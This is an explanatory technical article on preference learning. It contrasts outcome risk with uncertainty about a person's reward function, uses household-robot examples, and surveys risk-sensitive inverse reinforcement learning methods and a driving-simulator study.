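# Outcome risk and reward uncertainty in preference learning

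## Two reasons the value of an action can be unknown

In preference learning, a machine learning system infers what a person wants from what they do, or from which of two options they pick, and then acts on what it has inferred. Designers use it when nobody can specify the goal precisely enough for a machine to pursue. Such a system can be unsure of an action's value because it doesn't know how the action will turn out, even if it knows exactly what the person wants. It might also know exactly what will happen but be unsure whether the person would welcome it. Both kinds of uncertainty can produce the same probabilities over good and bad values, but they call for different responses.

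### Rewards, returns and policies

The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, a model of decisions that follow one another in time. At each step the world is in some state and an agent takes an action. A *reward function* assigns a number to that state and action, and the world then moves to a new state with probabilities that a transition function fixes. The reward function stands for what the person wants, and higher is better. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along one course of events, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ a little below 1:

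return = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

Because the transitions are random, the same policy produces different returns on different runs. The policy's *return distribution* describes how likely the different returns are, and its *expected return* is their average. Rigter (2022) points out in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that most algorithms maximise the expected return and ignore how much the return varies.

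### From behaviour to a reward function

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning goes the other way: it starts from behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The person whose behaviour supplies the evidence is the *demonstrator*, who (in the simplest version) knows their own reward function. The system that does the inferring is the *learner*. Behaviour seldom singles out one reward function, so a Bayesian learner keeps a list of candidates, or *reward hypotheses*, and spreads probability over them with Bayes' rule:

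P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of a reward hypothesis before any evidence. P(behaviour | R) is the *likelihood*, the assumed probability of the observed behaviour if R were the person's reward function. P(R | behaviour) is the *posterior*, the learner's probability for the hypothesis after seeing the behaviour.

Take a household robot that is clearing out a study and comes upon boxes of old letters. If the owner regards the letters as clutter, throwing a box out is worth +10. If the owner treasures them, it is worth −50. Packing the box away in the attic is worth 3 either way. The robot starts at even odds and then watches the owner throw one box out. Suppose people do what they want nine times in ten and slip up the tenth time. The likelihood of the throw is then 0.9 if the letters are clutter and 0.1 if they are treasures, so the posterior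 for clutter is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. A second box in the bin would raise it to about 0.99. (A fixed slip rate is a crude assumption. The common choice is the Boltzmann likelihood, under which people pick better options exponentially more often.)

That slip rate is *choice noise*, meaning inconsistency in what the person does or says, given what they want. It weakens the evidence, so the learner needs more of it, but it doesn't change the value of a box's contents and has nothing to do with couriers, weather or dice. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) has a related category. It separates the randomness of the world and ignorance about the world from "algorithmic uncertainty", the randomness that an agent's own computations introduce, for instance when it tries a random action in order to explore. Choice noise is the equivalent in the demonstrator,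 since it is also randomness in whoever is choosing.

### Two gambles with the same numbers

The robot's second job is to send a vase to the owner's relative. It knows that the reward is +10 if the vase arrives and −50 if it breaks. Action A is sending the vase with the only courier, who breaks one vase in ten. Action B is throwing out the next box of letters when the robot, after the single observation above, assigns probability 0.9 to clutter and 0.1 to treasure. In both cases, the robot can instead use the attic, a safe action with a certain reward of 3.

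A and B have the same mean, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, and the same variance, 0.9 × 6² + 0.1 × 54² = 324, so both have a standard deviation of 18. Someone who saw only their values and probabilities could not tell them apart.

The spread in A is *outcome risk*, which means that the return would vary even if the reward function were known, because events are random. The spread in B is *reward uncertainty*. The letters will certainly be gone, but the learner is uncertain which reward function the person holds. In the wider literature, outcome risk is a kind of *aleatoric* uncertainty and reward uncertainty is a kind of *epistemic* uncertainty. Rigter classes an unknown reward function as epistemic, along with unknown transition probabilities.

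In the vase example, a robot might also not know how often the courier breaks things. This would be epistemic uncertainty too, but about the world rather than the owner. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) uses a biased coin to distinguish epistemic uncertainty from outcome risk. As the flips accumulate, the posterior over the coin's bias converges on the true value, but each new flip remains just as random. Here the courier's record is long enough to establish a breakage rate of one in ten, so the robot's only uncertainty about breakage is outcome risk.

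Research on safe reinforcement learning has a similar pair of terms. In *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 72 papers and found no general definition of risk, so they proposed their own. A "domain risk" exists only where the same action in the same state can lead to better or worse results. An "exploration risk" is an undesirable event in a part of the environment the agent hasn't yet learned about, and enough knowledge removes it. Falling into a hole in a deterministic world is an exploration risk but not a domain risk, because an agent that knows where the hole is can always walk round it. A is a domain risk. B resembles the hole, except that the robot can't locate the danger by exploring the study and has to find out something about a person instead.

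### Where the two come apart

Suppose the robot sends a hundred vases, each in its own parcel with its own chance of breaking. The expected total is 400. Independent variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is 18 × √100 = 180, and the owner loses overall only if 17 or more vases break, which has a probability of about 2%. Now suppose the robot throws out a hundred boxes of the same sort of letters and hears nothing from the owner until the end. The expected total is again 400, but the actual total can only be +1,000 or −5,000. The standard deviation is 1,800, and the chance of an overall loss is still 10%. Some planning methods rely on the kind of averaging seen with the vases. They maximise expected return under the worst of several candidate models and disregard outcome risk within each, which Rigter considers natural when a policy will run many times and the fluctuations average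 out. A mistake in the reward function doesn't average out, because it recurs at every box.

How uncertainty adds up over repetitions depends on whether the repetitions are correlated. If all hundred vases travel in one van that crashes one time in ten, outcome risk behaves just like B. If every box holds a different correspondence, and the owner's feelings about one don't predict their feelings about the next, the spread of B's total shrinks to 180. Reward uncertainty is usually correlated across repetitions, because one person's reward function covers all the boxes.

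The difference between the two cases is clearer when the robot can ask the owner a question. If it asks about the letters first and gets a reliable answer, it throws the box out when the answer is "clutter" and puts it in the attic otherwise. The expected value of the decision rises from 4 to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3 = 9.3, so the question is worth asking if doing so lowers the value by less than 5.3. Choice noise reduces this gain. If the owner's answer is wrong one time in ten, the expected value after asking is about 8.1. Asking the owner about the vase achieves nothing, since the robot already knows what the owner wants and the owner doesn't know which parcel the courier will drop. An infallible forecast of breakages would also be worth 5.3, but the owner can't provide one.

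The two actions also differ for the owner. An owner who hands a vase to the courier takes the same gamble as the robot, however well they know their own preferences. In B, only the robot is uncertain, because an owner who throws out the letters knows whether the letters matter to them and knows that the bin men will take the box.

### Attitudes to spread

This changes whose *risk attitude* counts, meaning how much an agent lowers or raises the value it assigns to an option because the option's possible values are spread out. A risk-neutral agent compares only means, so it prefers either gamble, with a mean of 4, to the safe option, which is worth 3. For an agent that is not risk-neutral, two measures are common.

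Conditional value at risk, or *CVaR at level q*, is the mean of the worst fraction q of returns. At q = 0.2 it averages the worst fifth of cases, of which half are −50 and half +10, so A is worth −20. At q = 1 it is the ordinary mean. A is worth less than the safe action when q is below about 0.86, so even a mildly cautious agent would refuse it. Rigter, who states CVaR for costs (where the worst cases are the high ones), prefers it partly because it is "coherent", meaning it meets four consistency conditions. One is that improving some of an option's outcomes never lowers its value. Subtracting a penalty for variance is simpler but violates this condition. With a penalty of a tenth of the variance, A scores −28.4. If the vase's safe arrival is worth +70 instead of +10, the score falls to −71.6.

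*Entropic risk* is a risk-adjusted value, −b log E[exp(−return / b)], where E is the average over outcomes and a smaller b means more caution. At b = 100, A's value is 2.1, again less than the safe 3. The value approaches the mean of 4 as b grows, and falls to the worst outcome, −50, as b shrinks towards zero. O'Donoghue reaches the same formula, with τ = −b, as a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed payoff that an agent with an exponential utility function finds as desirable as the gamble. (His text places the risk-neutral limit at τ near 0, but in the formula it occurs at large positive or negative τ.) The certainty equivalent of several independent gambles taken together equals the sum of their separate certainty equivalents only if utility is exponential or, in the limit, risk-neutral.

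Applied to the totals, both measures register the difference that a single use hides.

| | One use of A or B | 100 uses of A | 100 uses of B | 100 uses of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 400 | 400 | 300 |
| Standard deviation | 18 | 180 | 1,800 | 0 |
| Chance of an overall loss | 10% | 2% | 10% | 0% |
| CVaR at q = 0.2 | −20 | about 140 | −2,000 | 300 |
| Entropic risk at b = 100 | 2.1 | 210 | about −4,770 | 300 |

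It matters that the measure is applied to the total return. Rigter calls this "static" risk, as opposed to "dynamic" risk, which applies the measure at every step and so compounds the caution. Dynamic CVaR at q = 0.2 would assign −20 to each vase and −2,000 to the hundred, the same as for the letters, because it does not account for the way outcomes average out across the vases.

Suppose the robot sees the owner keep a vase at home and take the sure 3. A broken vase may be worse for the owner than −50, or the reward function may be exactly as supposed and the owner may dislike gambles, as would anyone who judged A by its CVaR at q = 0.2. A learner that infers rewards from choices like A therefore needs some assumption about the demonstrator's risk attitude. It needs no such assumption for choices like B, because a risk-averse owner and a risk-seeking one with the same reward function treat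 the letters alike. When the robot itself acts on B, however, it needs an attitude to its own uncertainty, which its designers have to choose.

There is no reason for attitudes toward outcome risk and epistemic uncertainty to match, or even to point the same way. Finance and insurance commonly assume aversion to random returns. O'Donoghue's algorithm favors actions with high epistemic uncertainty, because an agent that tries actions it knows little about explores efficiently. This works when trying an action provides information about it. Throwing out the letters provides none unless the owner reacts, and by then the letters are gone. When the robot takes outcome risks on someone's behalf, it should arguably adopt that person's attitude toward them. Rigter gives the medical example of an aggressive treatment that is best for most patients but harms a few, and suggests that it might be better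 still to let each patient choose according to their own outlook on the risks.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

The economists' version of the distinction goes back to a 1963 paper by Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann. They begin by noting that "probability" can mean plausibility, which is a matter of logic, or a physical frequency, which can be measured by counting successes. *About Subjective Probability* (Bastianello and Vergopoulos, 2023) explains how they derive the first kind from the second. A "roulette lottery" has objective chances. In a "horse lottery", the state of the world determines which roulette lottery follows, and no probabilities are given for the possible states. A person's subjective probability for a state is the chance of winning that would make a roulette bet exactly as attractive to them as a bet on that state for the same prize. When the robot assigns a probability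 of 0.9 to the letters being clutter, it is indifferent between a prize if they are clutter and the same prize on a wheel that pays nine times in ten. Lu and colleagues connect these lotteries to the modern terms, attributing aleatoric uncertainty to roulette lotteries and epistemic uncertainty to horse lotteries.

Anscombe and Aumann's calibrated subjective probabilities enter the expected-utility formula just as objective ones do. An agent that follows the theory, chooses only once and can't ask anyone anything will therefore rank A and B equally. Many people instead prefer betting on known chances to betting on unknown ones, a pattern that economists call ambiguity aversion and that David Schmeidler later modelled within Anscombe and Aumann's framework. Whether this preference is a mistake has long been disputed, but preference learning doesn't have to settle the question, because the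 hundred boxes and the question to the owner distinguish A from B even for an agent with no ambiguity aversion.

"Aleatoric" comes from the Latin *alea*, for dice, and "epistemic" from the Greek for knowledge. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of "aleatoric" and "epistemological" probabilities in 1975, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Two faces of probability*. Engineers who estimate earthquake hazards adopted the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic". In their definitions, recorded in a National Academies Press volume, aleatory uncertainty is inherent in a random phenomenon, while epistemic uncertainty comes from incomplete knowledge and may shrink as data and research accumulate.

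That last clause has caused trouble because it leads people to define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) leave the classification to the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if not. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which people normally treat as random, although someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Similarly, in the courier example, a robot that could inspect the packing might foresee some of the breakages, and part of A's outcome risk would become uncertainty the robot could reduce.

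Something similar can happen with choice noise. Suppose the owner keeps letters from one aunt and bins the rest, but every reward hypothesis on the robot's list values letters by the box and ignores the sender. The owner's behaviour will look erratic to the robot, however many more boxes it sees. If the model included the sender, the robot could recognise the apparent noise as a preference. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes more generally that a richer model can find structure in what a poorer one had to treat as irreducible noise. *Position* (2025) reports that researchers disagree about what to call the poorer model's leftover error. Some call it aleatoric because even the best model in the chosen class would still have it, and others call it epistemic because a better class would not.

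By convention, preference learning treats the probabilities of events as part of the model and the reward function as the unknown to be learned. More data of the same kind may not reduce uncertainty about the reward, however. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that further samples reduce and a part that only data from a different source can remove. For example, a robot that has only watched its owner cook could watch for another year and learn nothing about the letters, though one question in the study would settle the matter.

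## How outcome risk enters the model of the demonstrator

The robot in the study assumed that its owner makes a mistake one time in ten, whatever is at stake. People are more careful when more is at stake. They rarely throw away treasured letters by accident, but they often take the slightly slower of two routes to work. The usual model of choice therefore treats worse mistakes as less likely, which requires the learner to have a single number for the value of each option. If an option has several possible outcomes, the learner needs a rule that reduces its return distribution to one number, and outcome risk enters inverse reinforcement learning through that rule.

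### The Boltzmann likelihood

The Bayesian version of the method goes back to Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their learner observes a series of states s₁, …, sₖ and the action the demonstrator took in each. They assume that the demonstrator follows one fixed policy, so the choices are independent once the reward function is given and their probabilities multiply:

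P(R | behaviour) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R)

Each factor after the prior is a *Boltzmann likelihood*:

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, b, R)), summing over all available actions b

The *action value* Q*(s, a, R) is the worth of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, if R is the reward function. The parameter β sets how consistent the demonstrator is. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always pick the best option. With two options and β = 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time if its action value is higher by 1, and 98% of the time if it is higher by 4.

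Ramachandran and Amir write the denominator as a normalising constant and include it in a single constant for the whole posterior. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the sum over actions explicitly, which is safer because the sum depends on R.

A record of behaviour also contains what happened after each action. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that these outcomes don't count as evidence about the reward as long as the learner treats the transition probabilities as fixed. The probabilities then multiply the likelihood of every reward hypothesis by the same amount, which cancels. If the owner hands a vase to the courier and it arrives in pieces, the robot learns about what the owner wants from the decision to send the vase, not from the breakage. The courier's unreliability can therefore affect the posterior only through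 the action values.

### The average inside the action value

Ramachandran and Amir define the action value of a policy π as

Q(s, a, R) = R(s) + γ E[V(s′, R)]

where s′ is the random next state and V is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there on. (In their version the reward depends on the state alone.) One of their examples has an action that leads to three different states with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Its value contains 0.4 V₁ + 0.3 V₂ + 0.3 V₃ and no other trace of the fact that the action is a gamble. A certain outcome with the same average would be exactly as attractive.

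The Boltzmann demonstrator is therefore risk-neutral. Ramachandran and Amir don't list this among their assumptions. They say that the demonstrator tries to maximise total accumulated reward, but that total is random, and the definition of Q adds the assumption that the demonstrator maximises its mean. Their experiments could not have exposed this assumption, because the simulated demonstrators considered only average reward. The experiments used random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of demonstrator, one partly trained by Q-learning (a standard algorithm that learns expected returns) and one that maximised expected reward a fixed number of steps ahead. The Bayesian method recovered these agents' rewards much better than an earlier algorithm did.

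It's easy to write down the alternative. Let Z(s, a, R) be the random return after action a, and let F be any rule that turns a return distribution into a number. Then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β F[Z(s, a, R)]) / Σ exp(β F[Z(s, b, R)])

If F is the mean, this is the standard likelihood. F could also be CVaR at some level q. For a demonstrator who maximises expected utility, F can be the certainty equivalent, which is the entropic risk if the utility function is exponential. Using expected utility itself would also work, but it would change the units and the meaning of β. Outcome risk and the demonstrator's attitude to it affect only the likelihood, so the prior and Bayes' rule stay the same.

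Replacing expected return with CVaR makes the computation harder. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler takes a random walk through the space of reward functions, and at every step it needs the action values for a new reward function. For a fixed policy, expected return is linear in the rewards, so the sampler can update the values with little computation and only has to replan when the best policy changes. This shortcut doesn't work for CVaR, which isn't linear in the rewards.

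### A refused gamble

In the vase example, the owner kept the vase at home for a certain reward of 3. Sending it would have brought +10 with probability 0.9 and −c with probability 0.1. The robot has two reward hypotheses, c = 50 and c = 100, gives each a probability of 0.5, and sets β = 1.

If the robot takes the owner to be risk-neutral, the gamble is worth 4 under c = 50 and −1 under c = 100. Under c = 50, refusing would be a mistake, which the owner makes with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.269. Under c = 100, refusing would be sensible, and the owner does so with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴) = 0.982. After a refusal, the posterior for c = 100 is therefore 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269) = 0.785.

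If the robot instead assumes that the owner judges gambles by CVaR at q = 0.2, the gamble is worth −20 or −45. Such an owner would refuse either way, so the refusal favours neither hypothesis and the posterior stays at 0.5. Other rules fall in between:

| Rule F for valuing the gamble | Value if c = 50 | Value if c = 100 | Chance of refusal if c = 50 | Chance of refusal if c = 100 | Posterior for c = 100 |
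|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.982 | 0.785 |
| CVaR at q = 0.9 | 3.3 | −2.2 | 0.417 | 0.995 | 0.704 |
| Entropic risk at b = 100 | 2.1 | −8.3 | 0.711 | 1.000 | 0.584 |
| CVaR at q = 0.5 | −2 | −12 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.502 |
| CVaR at q = 0.2 | −20 | −45 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The option the owner chose is worth 3 under both hypotheses, so the numerator of the likelihood is e³ under both. The likelihoods differ only in the denominator, because the hypotheses assign different values to what the owner passed up. A learner that treated the denominator as a constant would stay at 0.5 even with a risk-neutral model.

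Suppose the true value is c = 50 and the owner judges by CVaR at q = 0.2, so they refuse every time. A robot that assumes the owner is risk-neutral treats each refusal as more evidence of a higher breakage cost, and after five refusals its posterior for c = 100 is 0.998. More data makes it more confident in the wrong reward function. The opposite mistake is milder. If the owner is risk-neutral with c = 100 and the robot assumes they are very cautious, it learns almost nothing from the refusals and stays uncertain about c, which it could have learned by assuming risk neutrality.

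If the owner accepted and sent the vase, the second robot would use Bayes' rule and become nearly certain that c = 50, because its model gives that choice a probability of about one in ten billion under c = 50 and far less under c = 100. Since the choice is so improbable under both values, a sensible designer would instead conclude that the assumed risk attitude was wrong.

Choice noise can also make someone refuse a good gamble, but it can't replace caution in the model. Lowering β to 0.1 moves the risk-neutral refusal probabilities towards a half, to 0.475 and 0.599, because an erratic person chooses almost at random. Caution moves both towards 1. The two are hard to tell apart from a single refusal, but choice noise doesn't explain why someone would refuse the same gamble twenty times in a row.

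### Coherent risk measures

The designer of the robot had to guess F. In 2017 Majumdar, Singh, Mandlekar and Pavone presented a way to infer it from behaviour, which they called risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, extended the method to longer plans and tested it in a driving simulator; a journal published the extended version in 2018. They don't assume CVaR or any other particular rule. They assume only that F is a *coherent risk measure*, as CVaR is. Singh and colleagues state the four axioms of coherence for costs. For returns, where higher is better, they are:

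- Monotonicity: if X is at least as good as Y however events turn out, then F[X] ≥ F[Y].
- Translation invariance: adding a sure amount a to every outcome adds a to the value, so F[X + a] = F[X] + a.
- Positive homogeneity: multiplying all the stakes by λ ≥ 0 multiplies the value by λ, so F[λX] = λ F[X].
- Superadditivity (subadditivity, for costs): F[X + Y] ≥ F[X] + F[Y], so holding two gambles together is never worse than valuing them apart. Spreading one's bets can't hurt.

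The mean and CVaR meet all four conditions. Entropic risk fails the third, positive homogeneity. At b = 100, it values the vase gamble with c = 50 at 2.1. Doubling the stakes should double that value to 4.2, but it falls to −0.9.

Reasonable people may well become more cautious as stakes rise, so this failure may not count against entropic risk as a description of them. Singh and colleagues object to entropic risk for a different reason. They cite a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which implies that an expected-utility agent who is slightly averse to moderate risks must be absurdly averse to large ones. This happens in the example of the hundred boxes of letters, where setting b = 100 lowers the value of throwing out one box by only 1.9 but makes throwing out all hundred nearly as bad as a certain loss of 5,000.

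What makes the coherent class useful for inference is a representation theorem. With finitely many possible events, F is coherent if and only if there is a closed, convex set P of probability distributions over those events such that

F[X] = the minimum, over all q in P, of Σ q(i) X(i)

The agent acts as if it computed the expected return under each distribution in the set P and kept the lowest result. Singh and colleagues call P the *risk envelope*. The agent is risk-neutral if P contains only the true probabilities, and considers only the worst outcome if P contains every distribution. CVaR at q = 0.2 lies between these cases, as the agent can multiply the probability of any event by up to 1/0.2 = 5. The courier's breakage rate can therefore rise from 0.1 to 0.5, which again gives an expected return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20.

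Inferring someone's risk attitude then becomes a matter of finding a set of probabilities.

### Finding the set

For a single decision with a known reward function, Singh and colleagues begin with an envelope containing every possible distribution and use each demonstration to remove some. They find the distributions under which the observed action would be the best one available, and from those they pick the one that gives the action its lowest expected return. The demonstrator can't be more pessimistic about the action than that, so they remove every distribution that would give it a lower return. Each cut is a flat plane through the space of distributions, and they find it by solving a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

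In a variant of the vase example, the owner has a crate of glasses and can send any share of them in one parcel and keep the rest. Sending everything brings +10 or −50, keeping everything brings 3, and sending part of the crate brings a proportional mixture of the two. If the owner sends the whole crate, they must be acting on a breakage probability of at most 7/60, or about 0.117, the rate at which the gamble is worth exactly 3. The learner therefore discards all higher probabilities. If the owner keeps the whole crate, the return is 3 whatever the courier does, so the learner discards nothing. The procedure starts by assuming the most cautious possible demonstrator and relaxes that assumption only when the demonstrator takes a risk. The envelope it returns always contains the true one but may be too large.

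With enough demonstrations, the excess no longer affects predictions. Singh and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, the learned envelope yields exactly the demonstrator's actions. This result requires optimal demonstrations that densely cover the state space, and a cost function that is strictly convex in the action, so that there is always a single best action. In a simulated system with three possible disturbances, the learned envelope came close to the true one after about 20 demonstrations.

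When the reward function is unknown as well, they write it as a weighted sum of features. The unknown weights then multiply the unknown probabilities, which would spoil the linear program, so they treat each product as a variable in its own right and try to disentangle the two afterwards. (Whether behaviour can reveal both is a question for the next section.)

This approach becomes intractable for longer plans. A driver has a plan for each thing the car ahead might do, but an observer sees only the plan for what it did do, and the optimality conditions are too hard to solve without the missing plans. For this case Singh and colleagues fix the directions in which the envelope may shrink, then use maximum likelihood to estimate how far it shrinks in each direction, together with the feature weights. The likelihood is a Boltzmann formula with the mean replaced by a coherent risk measure, as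 in the substitution above. The method has no prior over reward functions, and it outputs one best-fitting combination of weights and envelope rather than a posterior. Caution also compounds over the plan because the model applies the risk measure anew at each stage, which Rigter calls a dynamic approach.

### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

In the driving study, ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive in a commercial simulator behind a car they knew was an "erratic driver". They had to follow it as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on, accelerated or braked, with probability 0.3 each, or changed lanes, with probability 0.1. Each participant had about a minute to get used to the simulator, then drove for a minute to provide training data and another minute for the test.

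Singh and colleagues modelled a driver as planning three seconds ahead, over two of the leader's manoeuvres. Six features described what the driver might want to avoid, including being too close, being too far behind, jerky acceleration and leaving the road. The envelope consisted of an upper and a lower limit on the probability of each manoeuvre. They compared this model with a risk-neutral one that had the same features and planning horizon, used a Boltzmann likelihood, and averaged over the true probabilities of the leader's manoeuvres. Both models predicted each 1.5-second stretch of the test minute.

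The risk-sensitive model predicted the gap to the leading car better for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22.0%, with an average of 10.6%. It predicted relative speed better for nine of the ten, by up to 23.1%, and 0.3% worse for the other. The results for sideways position were less consistent, which makes sense because the danger came from the leader's speed.

How much the risk-sensitive model improved predictions depended on the driver. For Participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths back, the improvement over the risk-neutral model was 22%. The risk-neutral model did better on four short stretches, all when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. At one point, when the gap had closed to under four lengths, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to braking, which is what the driver did, while the risk-neutral model gave more probability to trajectories that would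 have closed the gap further. Participant 4 followed at about three lengths. Their inferred envelope was small and centred near the true probabilities, and the two models predicted their driving about equally well.

The risk-neutral model predicted less well even though its weights were fitted separately and could have reflected a greater dislike of being close. The envelope therefore evidently captured something that the weights could not, at least within these six features. Singh and colleagues compared the two models' fitted weights. For participant 2, the weights on the features that govern following distance were similar, but the predictions still differed by 22%. For participant 5, whose improvement was about 13%, the weights also differed a good deal.

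The risk-sensitive model has more free parameters and contains the risk-neutral one as a special case, so a better fit on the training minute would have been weak evidence for it. The gains on a separate minute are stronger evidence. But the sample is only ten people with one test minute each, and a 3% advantage for a particular driver could easily be due to chance.

### Caution, ambiguity and mistaken odds

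The participants knew which four manoeuvres the leader could make and how often it chose a new one, but not the probability of each. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the setting therefore partly involves ambiguity, the economists' term for unknown probabilities, though a driver can get some idea of them from practice.

Daniel Ellsberg's urns illustrate the difference between known and unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people choose the first urn when offered $10 for drawing red, and choose it again when offered $10 for drawing black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, but a range of estimates can. Someone whose estimates for the second urn range from 40% to 60% red values a bet on either colour at its worst-case expected value, $4, and a bet on the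 first urn at $5.

This is the same formula as before, which is a problem for inference. A demonstrator who knows that the courier breaks one vase in ten, and who judges by CVaR at q = 0.2, behaves as though the breakage rate might be as high as 0.5. So does a risk-neutral demonstrator who thinks any rate up to 0.5 is possible and plans for the worst of them. The first is averse to outcome risk, and the second to ambiguity, which is epistemic uncertainty about the world. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that one model covers both, and it is an advantage for predicting a driver in the same game. But if the drivers learned the true odds, their aversion to ambiguity should fade and their aversion to risk should not, and the inferred envelope doesn't show how much of their caution would remain.

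The envelope can also reflect simple error about the odds. The true chance of braking was 0.3, but participant 2's envelope ran from roughly 0.5 to 0.85. A person who knows the odds and is only averse to risk never values a gamble above its true mean, which requires an envelope that includes the true probabilities, and participant 2's does not. Taken literally, it implies that participant 2 would pay at least half the prize for a bet on the leader braking, which wins only three times in ten. That looks like a mistaken belief combined with caution or ambiguity aversion. A fairer comparison for the risk-sensitive model would have been a risk-neutral model that also fitted the driver's beliefs about the odds, instead of one that assumed the driver knew the simulator's settings.

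The mixture matters when a machine acts on what it has inferred. An automated car that drives for participant 2 should arguably share their dislike of collisions and of risking them, but it has no reason to share their overestimate of how often other cars brake.

### Choosing the family in advance

In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) take the reward function as given, choose a family of risk attitudes in advance, and learn the parameters that pick out one member of that family.

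Their agent subtracts the outcome it expected from the one it got and passes the difference y through a function v, which can treat gains (y > 0) and losses (y < 0) differently. The value of an action is the expected outcome Q for which the transformed differences average to zero (or to another fixed level). Their simplest function is v(y) = (1 − κ)y for gains and (1 + κ)y for losses. With κ = 0, Q is the mean outcome. With κ = 0.5, a loss weighs three times as much as an equal gain, and the vase gamble with c = 50 is worth −5, because 0.9 × 0.5 × 15 = 0.1 × 1.5 × 45.

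They also use functions from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people actually choose. These functions curve differently above and below a reference point, so the same agent can avoid risk when facing gains and seek it when facing losses, as experiments suggest people often do. Singh and colleagues' models range from risk-neutral to worst-case and are not meant for a demonstrator who seeks risk.

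Ratliff and Mazumdar fit the parameters by gradient descent. For each trial setting, they compute the risk-sensitive action values, convert them into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann formula, and compare those with the observed choices. They tested this on simulated agents crossing a grid, whose moves went in the wrong direction 7% of the time. When the learner used the same family of functions as the agent, the learned policy always had the same most likely path as the true one. When they fitted an entropic function to an agent with a prospect-theory function, the most likely path was still correct, but the average distance between the true and learned choice probabilities was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the right family. The entropic function has a single parameter and can curve in only one direction, so it could not match the agent's function, which curved in both.

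The other test simulated passengers who decide whether to ride now or wait for a better price, using real prices and travel times from a ride-sharing service in Washington, D.C. So the experiments show that the method can recover a risk attitude of an assumed form, but they don't test whether real people's risk attitudes have that form.

Singh and colleagues object that a designer rarely knows the right family beforehand, and that each gradient step requires solving a full planning problem. Ratliff and Mazumdar, in contrast, criticize work that estimates a coherent risk measure alongside the reward for not separating the reward from the way the person decides. Their own parameters, such as a loss-aversion coefficient, are easier for an economist to interpret than a four-dimensional envelope. They get this clarity by assuming that the reward function is already known, but preference learning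 has to infer it.

### After 2017

*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applied the approach to active learning, in which the learner influences what data it gets, and cites both the original and extended papers. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also cites Singh and colleagues.

Work on Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has tended to keep the risk-neutral likelihood. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses it, despite the title, and so does *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which describes Boltzmann models as commonly used. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also applies the Boltzmann formula to ordinary optimal action values. It does use CVaR, but as a standard for the apprentice, the policy that the learner then follows under an uncertain reward function.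 The learner may therefore act cautiously while still modeling the demonstrator as indifferent to risk.

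## What behaviour can reveal about reward and about risk attitude

An owner may keep a vase at home because they strongly dislike broken vases or because they dislike gambling. In the calculations above, the robot had to make an assumption about one of these to learn about the other. Whether it can learn both depends mostly on how payoffs combine. If every choice ends in a single payoff, watching the owner for longer won't separate caution from a different reward function, but if rewards add up over several steps, caution can produce behaviour that an ordinary reward function doesn't explain.

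### One payoff at a time

Suppose the owner maximises expected utility, E[U(r)], where r is the reward and the *utility function* U sets how much each level of reward counts when they gamble. A risk-averse owner has a concave U, which flattens out as r grows, so a loss lowers utility more than an equal gain raises it. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general construction, in which an agent that maximises the expected value of a concave function of some quantity is risk-averse about that quantity. But this agent assigns every gamble the same value as a risk-neutral agent whose reward is U(r), so the two always make the same choices.

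In the vase example, suppose a breakage is worth −50, and U leaves the rewards 3 and 10 unchanged but turns −50 into −100. This U is concave, because its slope falls from about 1.9 below 3 to 1 above it. An owner with this reward function and this U accepts and refuses exactly the same gambles as a risk-neutral owner for whom a breakage is worth −100, whatever the courier's record. If slips follow the Boltzmann formula applied to expected utility, both owners also slip equally often. The likelihoods are then identical, so the posterior odds between the two explanations equal the prior odds however many choices are observed.

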